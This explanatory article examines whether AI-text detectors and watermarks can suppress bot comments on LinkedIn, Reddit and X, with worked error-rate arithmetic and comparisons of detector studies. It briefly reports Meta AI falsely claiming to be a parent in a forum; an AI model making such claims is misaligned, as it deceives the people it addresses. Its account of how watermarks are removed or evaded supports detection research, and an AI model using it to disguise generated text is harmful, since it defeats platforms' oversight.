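# Can AI-text detectors suppress bot comments on social platforms, and do platforms use them enough?

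## What is a bot comment, and how common are they?

A bot comment is a comment or reply that software writes and posts on a social platform with no person approving it. Spam scripts have done this for decades. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to do it with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write fluently. Once connected to an account, the model can reply to strangers at any hour, on topic and in good grammar. Several companies now sell detectors, which score how likely a text is to have come from such a model. Platforms like LinkedIn, Reddit and X could run one on every comment.

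Commsrisk, a news site for the telecoms industry, described a LinkedIn account that left a stream of comments over 24 hours, all following one formula. Each made a positive statement, usually with an exclamation mark, then added a second sentence that reused words from the post where this was easy. A post offering to teach A/B testing (comparing two versions of something to see which does better) would draw a reply like "That was a great example of A/B testing". Some of the people who had written the posts thanked the account for its interest. The number of comments gave it away, since no person comments that much, day after day. Any one of the replies could have come from a polite colleague, so software that reads only the words may struggle to detect such an account.

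Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, complained of bots on X that reply with bland commentary and often a question, which tempts the original poster to answer. The programs behind them are now a product category that the trade calls "reply guy tools".

### Bots, assisted writers and fake accounts

An AI-assisted comment is one that a person posts after using a language model to draft or polish it. If a sales manager asks ChatGPT for two friendly sentences about a colleague's promotion and pastes them in unchanged, the comment is still AI-assisted because a person decided to post it.

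An inauthentic account misrepresents who or what is behind it, and it doesn't need AI text to do so. Michigan Public's *That smiling LinkedIn profile face might be a computer-generated fake* (2022) describes a LinkedIn message that the researcher Renée DiResta received from a "Keenan Ramsey", who mentioned a group they both belonged to, added a grinning emoji and pitched some office software. The profile picture made DiResta look again. The name and face were deceptive, but a salesperson could easily have typed the pitch.

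Bot comments can also come from accounts that don't hide that they are bots. Willison (2024) highlighted an experiment in which Facebook's assistant, Meta AI, answered questions in groups when nobody had replied within an hour. In an education forum, it claimed to have a child in a New York programme for gifted pupils. The claim was false, but no operator was using the account to pose as a parent.

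A text detector analyzes only a comment's wording. If a bot and the sales manager post the same AI-generated text, their comments get the same score. Better accuracy cannot fix this, because the comments differ only in how they came to be posted. To remove bots and leave assisted writers alone, a platform needs other evidence, such as the timing and volume that exposed the LinkedIn account.

Researchers have had to make assumptions about who posts AI-written text, and they have made opposite ones. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which presents a system for finding bot accounts, hypothesizes that bots running on language models post AI-written tweets, so it treats AI-like wording as a sign of a bot. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) treats Reddit comments with a low "human probability" as written by people with a model's help.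 It sets the cutoff at the 30th percentile of that score, "for expositional convenience", so about 30% of the sample counts as AI-assisted whatever the real share is.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose a language model wrote 500 of the 10,000 comments that a platform runs through a detector. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same at any scale.

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
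|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Written by a person | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector correctly labels, here 450 of 500, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly labels as AI-written, here 190 of 9,500, or 2%. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector labels a text AI-written. With a higher threshold, the detector wrongly labels fewer human-written texts but misses more AI-written ones.

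The base rate is the share of all comments that are machine-written, 5% in this example. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are machine-written, here 450 of 640, or about 70%. Anyone deciding what to do with flagged comments needs to know the precision, but vendors can't give a single figure for it because it changes with the base rate. If machine comments fell to 1% of the total, the same detector would flag 90 machine comments and 198 human ones, and its precision would drop to 31%.

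Academic papers often summarize a detector's performance with a single figure, the AUC. This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC averages over every possible threshold for flagging text, but a platform has to pick one, usually a strict one. Two detectors with equal AUCs can perform very differently at strict thresholds.

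The same table also matters for anyone trying to measure how common AI text is. The detector flagged 6.4% of the comments when the true share was 5%. Epidemiologists have the same trouble with imperfect medical tests and correct for it with a formula known as Rogan–Gladen:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

With the numbers above, that is (6.4 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), which gives back 5%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) argues generally for treating a detector's score as a noisy measurement rather than a label, and estimates the error rates of six detectors separately by text length and for English and other languages.

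The correction matters most where AI text is rare, as on Reddit. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector and ran it over about 2.4 million texts from 2022 to 2024. The flagged share rose from 1.77% to 37.03% for articles on Medium, a blogging site, and from 2.06% to 38.95% for answers on Quora. Among 982,440 Reddit comments, it rose only from 1.31% to 2.45%. But the detector also wrongly flagged 1.70% of Reddit texts known to be written by people. Error alone can therefore account for the starting figure, and the correction lowers the final one to a little under 1%, assuming the detector caught nearly all the AI comments. On Medium and Quora, the same correction would make little difference to the rise.

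### The 2026 counts

Those numbers are two years old. The largest recent count comes from GPTZero, which sells a detector. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) analysed 43 million distinct posts that people had scanned with the company's browser extension between 23 February and 31 October 2026. The extension labels each post human, mixed or AI as the user scrolls. From July to October, it labelled 18% of posts on LinkedIn, Facebook, X, YouTube and Reddit as AI and another 3% as mixed.

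Pangram, a competitor, had published a smaller comparison in July. In *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, Spero (2026), who runs Pangram, analyzed 1,002,627 items that users of the company's extension had agreed to share since the extension launched in late April. LinkedIn supplied a third of the scanned items and 62% of the AI-written ones. The table below shows both companies' figures. Pangram's split by length comes from The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop*. The GPTZero figures for Medium and Substack, a newsletter service, come from Antipov (2026), *Интернет мёртв, но продолжает писать посты*, a Russian news report on GPTZero's analysis.

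| Platform | GPTZero, flagged as AI | Pangram, 50–250 words | Pangram, over 250 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 33% | 28% | 31% |
| Facebook | 25% | not covered | not covered |
| Substack | 16% | 12% | 10% |
| X | 13% | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | about 5% | 3% | 13% |
| YouTube | about 5% | not covered | not covered |

Two rival detectors with different users both rank LinkedIn at the top and Reddit near the bottom, and that ranking is probably reliable. The estimated levels of AI text are less certain, because both companies sell detection and gain from alarming numbers, and both samples consist of what self-selected users happened to see in their feeds. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Spero called the Pangram data a "lower bound", arguing that people who install a detector are also quicker to mute accounts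 that post AI text. That is plausible, but the bias could also run the other way, since people whose feeds are already full of generated posts have the most reason to install a detector. A software engineer who talked to Bloomberg for *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026) uses the GPTZero extension out of annoyance with such posts.

Hutchinson (2026), in *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*, reported that the share of posts flagged rose from about 10% in February to 19%. Part of that rise may only reflect a change of platforms, because the 10% is an average over LinkedIn, X and Reddit, while the 19% also includes Facebook and YouTube. LinkedIn alone gives a fairer comparison, and its share rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July, according to Bloomberg. The overall figure has stayed at 18–19% since July. GPTZero credits the platforms'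 measures against AI content, which would explain the plateau, but the plateau doesn't prove that they caused it.

### What is known about comments

Nearly all of this evidence concerns posts rather than comments. GPTZero's help page says its extension also scans comments, but the company presents its results as shares of posts. Academic work also tends to focus on posts. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) covers 872,469 LinkedIn posts, and its models use comments only to measure how much response a post got.

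It is risky to apply the figures for posts to comments, because the share flagged rises with length and most comments have no more than 300 characters. According to GPTZero's breakdown, reported by Antipov, the extension flagged 5% of posts of up to 300 characters, 28% of those between 600 and 1,000, and 38% of those between 1,000 and 2,000. People may be less likely to use AI for short posts, or the detector may miss more machine text when it has less to read. We can't tell which from the flagged share alone. The data also leave out very short texts, because GPTZero doesn't classify them and Pangram ignores anything of 50 words or fewer, such as the eight-word reply about A/B testing.

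Pangram has figures for replies above its 50-word minimum, and they differ widely between platforms. On Reddit, Spero found that 98.1% of replies were human-written, while Pangram flagged 11.6% of top-level posts as AI. Spero puts Pangram's false-positive rate at roughly one in 10,000, and if that holds for replies, false positives account for almost none of the remaining 2%. Spero credits Reddit's spam policy with effectively eliminating accounts that generate replies automatically. The 50-word minimum could also explain the low share of AI replies, because it would have excluded bots that post one-liners.

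Shibu (2026), in *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?*, cites Pangram for the claim that AI wrote 30% of public LinkedIn comments from April through June. Pangram gives the same share for all short LinkedIn items, so that figure may have been mislabeled as one for comments. Spero found that a LinkedIn post was 1.35 times as likely as a comment to be AI-generated. If the 30% and 41% in the table describe posts, this ratio implies that AI wrote between 22% and 30% of comments, or roughly a quarter of the comments longer than 50 words that Pangram's users saw. When Spero compared items of similar length, comments were slightly more likely than posts to be AI-generated.

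One academic study, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), ran two openly published detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, over 223,775 comments from 149 Reddit communities. It found that machine-like comments had not grown faster after ChatGPT's release in communities where people go for information than in comparison communities. Fast-DetectGPT showed a relative fall of 5.7%, but Binoculars did not reproduce it. Because the study compares the two groups, it would not detect an equal rise in both.

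LinkedIn disputes the outside estimates, though according to Shibu it offered no comparable figures. It is right that the vendors' estimates differ widely. Originality.ai, a third detection company, classed 81.2% of 5,000 LinkedIn posts from July as likely AI in its *LinkedIn AI Content Study*, about twice the share GPTZero and Pangram found. For Reddit posts, its figure was just under half, compared with GPTZero's 5%. Some of the gap arises because the LinkedIn study included only posts of 100 words or more on nine chosen topics, and some because Originality.ai's threshold, as Shibu describes it, is anything beyond a moderate amount of AI use.

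Even if these counts were perfect, they would not separate the sales manager from the bot. Figures for automation have to come from the platforms, which can see how a comment arrives. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (2026) that LinkedIn blocked billions of automated comment attempts within a few months of 2026. That count leaves out the bot comments that reached members. Digg, a smaller link-sharing site, fared worse. It shut down its app in March 2026 and laid off staff, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, quotes the company's account that spammers and automated accounts had found its test version "within hours".

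## How does software tell AI-written text from human text?

Detectors rely on three kinds of evidence. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, both used in the Reddit study, run a language model over a text to measure how predictable its wording is. Pangram's detector is a classifier, a neural network trained on examples to tell AI text from human text. A watermark detector checks for a hidden pattern that the model's maker added as the model generated the text.

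### Scoring how predictable the words are

To write a sentence, a language model calculates how probable each word in its vocabulary is as the next one, draws one according to those probabilities, and repeats. (Models actually use tokens, which can be parts of words.) Software can run the same calculation on an existing text, one word at a time, and record the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. AI text mostly gets high probabilities because models tend to draw probable words, while people choose improbable words more often.

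The standard summary of those probabilities is the average log-likelihood:

average log-likelihood = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of words, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of each word given all the words before it. Dividing by n puts long and short texts on the same scale. The log of a probability is never above zero, so a score closer to zero means a more predictable text. The table shows the calculation for two five-word replies, using invented probabilities and natural logs.

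| First reply | Probability | Log | Second reply | Probability | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 0.05 | −3.00 | Thanks | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| for | 0.60 | −0.51 | for | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| sharing | 0.50 | −0.69 | ruining | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| this | 0.40 | −0.92 | my | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| insight | 0.10 | −2.30 | lunch | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| **Average** | | **−1.48** | | | **−3.11** |

With a threshold of −2.3, a detector would label the first reply as AI and the second as human. Most of the gap between their scores comes from the word "ruining". Many people type "Thanks for sharing this insight" without AI help.

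On real text the gap is much narrower. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) scored 200-token passages with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Human passages averaged −3.46 and machine passages −3.00, but the standard deviation within each group was more than 0.4. The groups therefore overlap heavily, and any threshold between them mislabels many human and machine texts.

A second weakness is that the detector doesn't have the request that produced the text. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this "the capybara problem". When asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, GPT-4 wrote about a Dr. Capy Cosmos, who peers through telescopes "with his large, round eyes". The passage is predictable given the request, but without it, a capybara doing astrophysics is very improbable. The scoring model gave the passage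 a higher surprise score than the average human text, so a detector that relied on this score alone would have labeled it human.

A simple scorer can also mistake human writing for AI text. Famous documents such as the Declaration of Independence appear many times in the training data of language models, so the models assign a high probability to every word, and the scorer classifies the documents as AI-written.

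### How Binoculars compares two models

Binoculars corrects for the missing request by estimating how surprising the text ought to be. It uses two closely related models, by default the openly downloadable Falcon-7B and a version of it tuned to follow instructions, Falcon-7B-Instruct. The calculation has three steps:

1. Falcon-7B-Instruct scores the actual text. The result is its log-perplexity, which is the average log-likelihood with the minus sign removed.
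2. At every position, Falcon-7B gives its own probabilities for all the words that could come next. The software works out how surprising a word drawn from that prediction would be, on average, to Falcon-7B-Instruct. The average over all positions is the cross-perplexity.
3. The Binoculars score is the log-perplexity divided by the cross-perplexity.

Suppose only three words could follow "Thanks for". Falcon-7B gives "sharing" a probability of 0.6, "posting" 0.3 and "nothing" 0.1, while Falcon-7B-Instruct gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A word's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of its Falcon-7B-Instruct probability. The expected surprise is the average weighted by Falcon-7B's probabilities, 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.92. The actual surprise is 0.69 if the comment continues with "sharing", which is less than expected, and 2.30 if it continues with "nothing", which is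 two and a half times the expected figure.

Binoculars labels a text as AI-written when the ratio of its actual surprise to its expected surprise is below 0.901. In the Capy Cosmos passage, about a capybara astrophysicist, the next word is hard for both models to predict, so the expected surprise rises along with the actual surprise and the ratio stays low. The passage scored 0.73, so Binoculars correctly labeled it as AI-written.

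DetectGPT, an earlier method, makes many slightly altered copies of a text and checks whether the original is more probable under a language model than the copies, as AI text tends to be. Fast-DetectGPT replaces the copies with a quicker calculation on the model's probabilities.

Binoculars needs no examples of AI text to learn from, so it can work on the output of many different models. Hans and colleagues explain that its score estimates how likely it is that a similar language model could have produced the text. This is narrower than the label "AI" implies, because a model could also have produced a bland comment that a human wrote.

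### How a classifier learns from matched pairs

To build a classifier, developers train a neural network to tell a set of human texts from a set of AI texts, without specifying which features matter. The network may well pick up stylistic habits of AI models. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) mentions some, such as a fondness for the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and for the word "quietly". The network will also pick up any other difference between the two sets. If the human texts were 40-word restaurant reviews and the AI texts were 400-word essays, it could separate them perfectly by length without learning how AI writing differs from human writing.

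Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how Pangram avoids this problem. They gathered about 28 million human documents, more than half of them reviews, and kept only text from 2021 or earlier so that it would include little AI writing. For each human document in the training set, they used a "mirror prompt" to have a language model write a counterpart on the same subject and of about the same length.

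For a review, the prompt gives the name of the business, the star rating and the word count. For a student essay, one prompt asks for a title that would suit the essay, and a second asks for a new essay under that title. Sometimes the model continues from the opening sentences of the original, which makes its style more like the human author's. Emi and Spero also filter out telltale phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay about", because otherwise the network would learn to detect only those.

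Adding more pairs helped only up to a point. Accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples for each kind of text, and even with a million examples in total the network could not get above 98%. Emi and Spero think that most pairs are so easy to tell apart that the network soon stops learning from them. Their answer is to look for hard cases among the detector's own mistakes, a technique that engineers call hard negative mining:

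1. Train a first version on 360,000 examples.
2. Run it over the large pool of human documents and collect those that it wrongly labels as AI, up to 10,000 for each kind of text.
3. Have a language model write a counterpart for each of them.
4. Add the documents and their counterparts to the training set, retrain, and repeat until a round brings no improvement.

The counterparts in step 3 keep the network from overcorrecting. Suppose the first version flags gushing five-star reviews that real customers wrote. If the developers added only those reviews to the training data, the network could learn that gushing reviews are human-written and start to miss the fake ones. Pairing each genuine review with a gushing AI-written one makes the network rely on subtler differences.

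This process cut the overall false-positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on human documents that Emi and Spero had kept out of training, and the rate for Wikipedia articles from 5.34% to 0.05%. In the earlier example of a platform with 9,500 human comments, the drop in the overall rate would mean about two false flags instead of about 218.

That comparison holds only if comments behave like the documents in the test, and they may not. Social media comments are not among the ten kinds of text in Pangram's training pool. The closest are reviews and answers to questions. For the separate benchmark comparing Pangram with its rivals, Emi and Spero removed emojis and rejected AI texts of fewer than 50 words, so a typical LinkedIn reply would have been too short. The company has had more than two years to retrain its detector since then, but the published method doesn't show how well the detector would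 work on a one-line reply.

### How a watermark works

A scorer or classifier has to infer where a text came from. With a watermark, the company running the model ties the model's word choices to a secret key, and anyone with the key can later check a text for that link.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes two watermark designs. In the first, the software uses the key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before choosing each word. It raises the score of every green word by a fixed amount, then draws the next word as usual. The text still reads normally, but green words appear more often than they would without the watermark.

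To test a text, the detector rebuilds the lists with the same key and counts the green words. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a person writing without the key will choose a green word about half the time, so a 200-word human text should contain about 100 of them. The standard deviation is √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A text with 130 green words is therefore more than four standard deviations above the expected count, and only about one in 75,000 human texts would reach that count by chance. The same proportion in a 20-word comment, 13 green words, is weak evidence, because about 13% of human comments of that length would have at least that many by chance.

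Watermarks have an advantage over the other two methods because this arithmetic lets the developer calculate the false-positive rate in advance, without samples of human writing. The rate should also hold for people with an unusual style or limited English, since the test measures agreement with a key and ignores how natural the writing sounds.

The second design leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only the source of randomness used to pick words. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text can work this way. The model draws several candidate words as usual. The key and the preceding words determine a number for each candidate, which looks random to anyone without the key. The candidates then go through a knockout tournament in which the higher number wins. The detector recalculates these numbers for the words in a text and averages them, and watermarked text has a higher average.

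Anthropic, whose Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text, gives the example "The weather today was cold and…". The next word might be "overcast" or "grey", and the key determines which. It doesn't push the model towards very unlikely words such as "nubilous". When only one word fits, as after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", the key can't affect the choice, so that word carries no signal. Detection requires many words where the model had a choice, which makes short and factual texts hard to test. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), the EU's code for AI companies exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking, and most comments are shorter than that.

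### Which models carry a watermark

Google has marked text from Gemini's consumer products since 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI followed in 2026, when EU law began to require a machine-readable mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models that carry a text watermark, from the newest, Fable 5.2, back to Opus 3. The watermark applies worldwide, including to text that developers' programs request through the API, the interface a bot would use. It may be unreliable for six of the older models if the developer changes the settings that control randomness.

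OpenAI's watermark can miss bot comments. Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, reported on 5 October that OpenAI would start marking eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex within weeks, but only in the EU. API customers can opt in, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, but someone who runs a network of fake commenters has no reason to do so.

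Even where the mark exists, a platform may be unable to check for it. Each company uses its own key, and Nemecek and colleagues found no detection service that the companies share. A platform would have to test each comment with every company's detector, because a negative result from one would not rule out another company's mark. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to selected businesses that need to check marks on their own Claude output. The list doesn't include social platforms that want to screen other people's comments. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* also describes access that starts with researchers.

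Like any text detector, a watermark check can't distinguish a bot from a person who used a model for help. If someone has Claude translate a reply they wrote, the translation carries the watermark because Claude generated every word. Having Claude proofread the reply instead would leave little or no watermark.

Watermarking mostly fails to identify text from openly downloadable models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. The software that picks each word adds the watermark, not the model itself, and people who run a model on their own computer control that software. They can switch the watermark off or use a program without one.

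In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) propose building the mark into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by altering only the final layer. The mark would then be present whatever software ran the model. In their tests on two models, it was harder to remove through further training than earlier marks of this kind. They have released watermarked versions of four popular open models. But the method only helps if bot operators download the marked versions, and they can keep using the unmarked copies already in circulation.

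### Why a detector can fail on unfamiliar text

Most bot comments therefore have to be caught without a watermark, and scorers and classifiers both work best on text similar to what they were developed on. Ghostbuster, a classifier tuned on ChatGPT's output, did well on ChatGPT, but Hans and colleagues found that it could not reliably detect text from Llama. Models differ in their training data and in the style their makers reward, so a classifier trained on one model's text may not recognize another's.

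When a company releases a new model, even one from a familiar family, some of those habits change. In a benchmark that Emi and Spero ran to compare their own product with its competitors, the commercial detectors GPTZero and Originality.ai did far worse on GPT-4 than on older models. Emi and Spero suggest that GPT-4 may have been too recent to be in those detectors' training data. Developers usually respond to a new model by collecting text from it and retraining the detector. Mirror prompts make this fairly simple, because developers can reuse the old human documents and have the new model write new counterparts. Until the update is ready, the detector's error rate on the new model is unknown.

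Detectors can sometimes catch text from models they weren't trained on. Emi and Spero also tested Pangram on seven open models it hadn't trained on, and it caught more than 99.6% of texts from each at a false-positive rate of 1%. The test was fairly easy because some of those models were closely related to ones Pangram had trained on. Vicuna's developers, for example, trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. The result still suggests that text from different chatbots is similar enough for some of what a classifier learns to apply to new models. Vendors have to test their detectors on each new model and retrain them when they miss too much of its text.

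The kind of text matters as much as the model. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for social media. For each of 73,521 real messages from Reddit and Telegram, they had two open models, Gemma and Qwen, write a reply of about the same length that the user might have written. The prompt included a description of the user drawn from earlier messages. On messages from users it had not seen in training, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.969.

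They then ran it on tweets from real bot accounts, which other researchers had identified from messages that gave the accounts away. The AUC fell to 0.714. The tweets came from a different platform and probably from different language models. Wrong labels may also explain some of the fall, because an account that uses AI doesn't necessarily use it for every tweet. On the same tweets, a classifier trained on a different social media dataset scored 0.582, and Binoculars, with a different pair of models to cover more languages, scored 0.550, barely better than guessing.

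Binoculars has no training examples that could become outdated, but scorers still need a threshold, and a threshold that suits one kind of writing can be wrong for another. Janga and Zhan set a single log-likelihood threshold for 50-token passages, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5% across a mix of Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews. It wrongly flagged 13.2% of the human-written Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of the human-written news passages. A platform that took its threshold from published tests on news articles could get a different false-positive rate on comments, and would need a large sample of comments known to be human-written to measure it.

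## How accurate are the best detectors on longer text?

In 2023 there were good reasons to think that detectors did not work. That July, OpenAI withdrew its own detector, six months after releasing it, because it was too inaccurate. A much-cited academic study of 14 tools concluded that they were "neither accurate nor reliable" (quoted in Indicator's *what i learned running an adversarial test on an ai text detector*). The study did not include Pangram, and the papers describing Binoculars and Pangram's classifier came out only in 2024. The science journalist Requarth opposes some uses of detectors but thinks the newer evidence of their accuracy is strong, and in *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix* asks critics of detection to stop relying on the old studies.

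### A 2025 comparison of four detectors

Much of that evidence comes from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago working paper by Jabarian and Imas. They collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020. For every passage, they had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart on the same topic and of about the same length. They ran all the texts through three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, a free classifier that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 output.

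The table gives the share of human passages that each detector wrongly flagged.

| Human text | Passages | Average words | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 1,000 | 967 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 53% |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 69% |
| News articles | 300 | 460 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 78% |
| Blog posts | 200 | 199 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 65% |
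| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 52% |
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 31% |

The commercial detectors also missed little AI text. Pangram caught every AI-written novel excerpt and résumé, and at worst it missed 2% of Gemini's restaurant reviews. GPTZero missed 7% of those reviews and Originality.ai missed 4.5%. RoBERTa, the free tool, missed up to 51% of the AI text in some categories, so someone who tried only that tool would still conclude that detection doesn't work.

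These figures overstate the accuracy of all four detectors, because Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds after seeing the scores. For each detector and kind of text, they used the threshold that maximized the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A platform can't tune its threshold this way, because it doesn't know which of its comments are AI-written.

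They also tried fixed thresholds, which are closer to what a platform would use. With a threshold of 0.5 for everything, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI text, depending on the model that wrote it. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed at most 2.9% of the AI text. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of the human passages but missed 37% of the text written by Claude Opus 4.

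### What happens under a strict limit

Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide what false-positive rate it can tolerate, which they call a policy cap, then adjust the detector's threshold to stay below it. At a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed no more than 0.4% of the AI text from any of the four models. Originality.ai missed 0.8% of Gemini's text, 7% of GPT-4.1's, 10% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 23% of Claude Opus 4's. GPTZero missed all of the AI text.

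GPTZero's apparent collapse comes from the way it scores text. Its false-positive rate stayed at 0.7%, or about 14 passages, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so those passages must have scored above 0.9. They apparently scored as high as AI text does, in which case no threshold would clear them and still catch AI text. When Jabarian and Imas raised the cap on false positives to 1%, GPTZero again missed less than 3% of the AI text. A platform that could accept a 0.7% false-positive rate could use GPTZero, but one that needed 0.5% would have to find another detector or combine the score with other evidence.

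### What a scan costs

At 2025 prices, scanning a passage cost an average of 2.3 cents with Pangram, 4.1 with Originality.ai and 5.7 with GPTZero across the six kinds of text. Most of those texts are far longer than a comment. Passages under 50 words cost about 0.16 cents with Pangram, 0.29 with Originality.ai and 0.40 with GPTZero.

Jabarian and Imas also calculate a cost per AI text caught by dividing the fee per scan by the share of AI text the detector catches. For Pangram this gives 2.3 cents overall and 0.17 cents for the shortest texts. But the formula leaves out the cost of scanning human text, which a platform can't avoid. If 5% of comments were machine-written, the platform would pay for 20 scans for each machine-written one, and the cost per short comment caught would rise to about 3.3 cents. Scanning a million short comments would cost about $1,600, so a platform with 100 million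 a day would pay about $160,000 daily, although a customer of that size would surely negotiate a discount or build its own detector.

### Text from before ChatGPT

Even with no errors in 1,992 passages, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15%, or about one in 660. This estimate uses a statistical rule of thumb for tests with no errors, which divides three by the number of cases. Pangram may also have had an advantage, because its pool of human documents consisted mostly of reviews, and the Amazon and restaurant reviews in the test came from public datasets, so some may have been in its training data.

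Larger tests can use writing from before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone had a model that could write well, so almost every flag is a mistake. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, did this with 7,462 applications submitted from 2020 to 2025 to a master's programme in public policy at an American university. Each included five essays, mostly of 250 to 500 words. ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so Isley and colleagues assume that no applicant used a language model from 2020 to 2022.

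GPTZero and Pangram both classify texts as "AI", "mixed" or "human", and GPTZero also gives a confidence level. The table shows the lowest and highest yearly false-positive rates for 2020 to 2022.

| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one essay wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram, "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |
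| GPTZero, "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |

Counting "mixed" as AI raises Pangram's error rate per essay more than tenfold. The rates per applicant are higher than the rates per essay because each applicant wrote five essays, any of which could be wrongly flagged. A platform that punished an account for a single flagged comment would face the same problem with far more than five texts per person. Most of the highest rates are from 2022, and a few of those flags may be correct, since some writing tools built on language models were already being sold.

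Isley and colleagues also found that the detectors reacted to text in the files that the applicants hadn't written, including leftover formatting, page headers and the essay questions. Removing this text changed the label on 1,015 essays from across the six years, 865 of them from AI to not AI. On a social platform, quoted posts and automatic signatures might cause similar trouble.

People do much worse than the software. Five admissions officers each judged up to 100 essays from 2023 and 2024, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI, and reached an AUC of 0.70 against GPTZero's labels.

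### Twenty thousand old web pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports a similar check on a newer version, Pangram 4. The study randomly sampled 20,100 pages with at least 500 characters of text from web archives of 2019 to 2021 and submitted up to 750 words of each. Pangram 4 flagged two pages, even counting "mixed" results as flags. The study didn't test GPTZero.

On the admissions essays, by contrast, most of Pangram's errors came from the "mixed" label. Isley and colleagues used version 3.1, so the company may have fixed the problem since. Alternatively, polished admissions essays may resemble AI text more than ordinary web pages do. None of these studies ran both versions on the same old texts, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

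The web team also tested a free model from Pangram's developers, and it performed much worse. It flagged 1,593 of the same 20,100 pages, none of which Pangram 4 flagged. The team had set the free model's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 1% on benchmark texts, but the rate was 4.5% on old English-only pages and 28.5% on pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. A platform that ran the free model to save money could not rely on the paid model's accuracy figures.

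### Lightly edited text

Detectors often flag text that a person wrote and a model tidied, though the right label for such text is arguable. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, a 2026 study of published research abstracts, found that Pangram flagged 64–80% of lightly AI-edited abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. These are not strictly false positives, because a model changed the words, but the writers are not bots.

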